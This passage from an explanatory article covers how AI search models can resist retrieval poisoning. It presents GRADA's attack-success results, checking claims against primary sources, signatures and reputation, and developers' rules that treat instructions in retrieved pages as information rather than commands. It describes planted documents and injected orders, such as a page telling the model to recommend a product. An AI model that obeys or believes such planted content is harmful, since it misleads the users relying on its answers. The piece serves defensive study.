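2. GRADA measures how similar each pair is, and subtracts a penalty if the two also closely resemble the question.
3. Each document passes part of its score to the documents it resembles, and this repeats until the scores settle.
4. The model reads only the five documents with the highest scores.

The table shows results for GPT-3.5-Turbo with one planted document per question. The last two columns give its accuracy when nobody had planted anything.

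| Question set | Attacks that worked, without GRADA | With GRADA | Accuracy without GRADA | With GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, which may have little in common. GRADA can therefore discard a document needed for the answer, and accuracy fell by 14 points. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge both this weakness and the method's assumption that planted documents are a minority. They planted only one per question because an attack with five had succeeded every time.

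The filter example violates that assumption. Suppose the press releases have a similarity of 0.95 to one another and 0.6 to the polished page, and the engineer's page has a similarity of 0.3 to every other page. Without the penalty for resembling the question, each press release scores 0.23, the polished page 0.18 and the engineer's page 0.12. If the model reads only the top three, it reads the same press release three times. Merging the copies first would help, but the engineer's page would still come last, because it is the only one that contradicts the others.

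### Checking the claims that carry the conclusion

The remaining option for judging content is to look for evidence outside the retrieved pages. Checking everything would be slow, since five pages with 20 claims each would need 100 checks. A model can save most of that work:

1. It drafts an answer and lists the claims that support it.
2. It removes each claim in turn and keeps those whose removal would change the answer.
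3. It traces each of these to its primary source, such as a test report, a law or a set of measurements.
4. It checks that the page reports the source correctly and that the source was in a position to know.
5. If it finds no such source, it leaves the claim out or tells the user that nobody has confirmed it.

In the example, the 99% figure traces back to a press release that mentions no test, and the polished page names nobody to ask. The 92% figure traces back to report 114 on North Laboratory's own website, so the model answers 92%. The press release is also a primary source, but only for what the manufacturer claims.

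To defeat this rule, a dishonest author has to fake the primary source too. That takes only a little more work than typing "verified", since a fake laboratory needs little beyond a website like the one Burke built for her invented deodorant. The model therefore has to keep checking sources until it reaches one the author doesn't control, such as an accreditation body's register or a second laboratory.

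Zhu and colleagues recommend checking a claim before it enters an agent's notes as well as at the end. The defences they tested did not stop every false conclusion, and in some of the runs they inspected, agents had saved false evidence early and reused it when writing.

Some true claims will fail the check because their sources aren't public. A reporter may have promised an interviewee confidentiality, and a manufacturer may not have permission to publish a laboratory's full report. A model should treat these claims as unconfirmed rather than false.

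### Favouring signed documents

An engine could give more weight to signed documents, because forging a digital signature is much harder than copying a logo.

Suppose the manufacturer signed her press release and nobody else signed anything. A model that treats a signature as support for the claim will answer 99%. The manufacturer can game this rule without forging anything, by signing an exaggeration with her own key.

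The signature is more useful as evidence of origin. If it survives on the three copies, it shows that they are one document from the company that sells the filter, so the engine doesn't have to infer this from shared mistakes. A signature on report 114 would be even more useful, because the laboratory did the measuring. The weight an attestation deserves therefore depends on what the attester knows about the claim.

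Penalizing unsigned pages would hurt most honest authors, especially those with good reason to hide their names, such as an employee who leaks failed test results.

### The five pages under each rule

The last column of this table shows what would happen if the engineer had invented his readings and report 114 didn't exist.

| Rule | Answer | Reason | If the readings were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
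| Count pages | 99% | Four pages against one | 99% |
| Judge only the argument | 92% | Only the plain page gives evidence | 92% |
| Follow reputation | 99% | The best-known sites printed the press release | 99% |
| Discount text written for machines | 99% | The press release reads like ordinary news | 99% |
| Count independent sources | 99% or a tie | Depends on whether the polished page counts as a copy | 99% or a tie |
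| Check the main claims | 92% | The laboratory's report confirms it | No confirmed figure |
| Favour signed documents | 99% | Only the manufacturer signed | 99% |

Checking is the only rule that gives a different answer when the readings are false. The other rules rely on the five pages and the engine's information about their publishers, which would be the same however much lead the filter removes.

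One example can't rank the rules, and this one favors checking because the report is online. If the newspaper had paid for its own test, following reputation would have worked well. Checking would have found no confirmed figure if North Laboratory had never published its report, even though the engineer was right.

### What developers have published

Developers' public rules cover whether a model should follow instructions in a document more fully than how much it should believe the document. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. In September 2025 the levels were Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, according to the *Model Release Notes*.

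A model receives retrieved pages as tool output, which has no authority by default, so an order on the polished page to recommend the K2 should have no effect. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program presumably wants it to follow the installation steps in the documentation. The exception is sensible, but it gives attackers a reason to disguise an order as a necessary step.

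On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The new version also updates the rules on conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

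Authority levels can't settle whether the filter removes 99% or 92% of lead, because none of the five pages in the example has to contain an order. An August 2026 guideline that covers false or unsupported premises is more relevant. It would apply if a user asked why the K2 removes 99% of lead, but the model would still need a way to find out that the premise was wrong.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. It should also judge how reliable its sources are, for instance by trusting an established programming tool more than a low-quality website. This weights sources by reputation, but the constitution doesn't give a formula or explain how to recognise copies.

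Google's spam policies apply to publishers rather than models. Since 2024 they have prohibited producing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software wrote them. They also prohibit publishing third-party content on an established site to exploit its reputation. When Google removes a page from its search index for spam, it also keeps the page out of its AI answers. The policies don't require a page's claims to be true, so a single well-written page with a false figure may not violate them.

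### Reputation or content?

The main disagreement is over how far a model should rely on who published something. Those who favour reputation can point out that a model can generate a thousand plausible pages for a few dollars, while a record of accurate work takes years to build. Those who favour content can answer that a publisher's reputation is no guide to evidence the publisher hasn't examined, as with the newspaper and the press release. Relying on reputation also entrenches established sites, because if assistants mostly cite them, new sites get fewer readers and fewer chances to build a record. Martinez lists such barriers to entry among the risks of AI search.

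How far evidence can make up for an unknown source depends largely on whether the model can check it. Suppose a figure from an established site has an 80% chance of being accurate, and one from an unknown site 30%. The unknown site's author adds a table of readings that nobody can trace, and such tables are twice as common with accurate figures as with false ones. The chance that her figure is accurate rises to only 46%. If the model instead finds the report on the laboratory's own website, and this is 20 times as likely when the figure is accurate, the chance rises to 90%. Her figure is then more likely to be accurate than the established site's, provided that site offers no evidence of its own.

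Reputation therefore deserves more weight when a model can't check a claim, for example when a witness describes a private meeting. When a report, calculation or dataset is available, a model that relies on reputation instead ignores evidence it could have used.

An engine could also limit the advantage of established sites by reserving some of its checks for unknown ones. If it checks only sources it already trusts, an accurate new site will never build a track record. Each unknown site that passed would make later searches less dependent on famous names. Spammers would try to use up these checks, so the engine would need to limit how many it uses on sites that appear to have the same owner.
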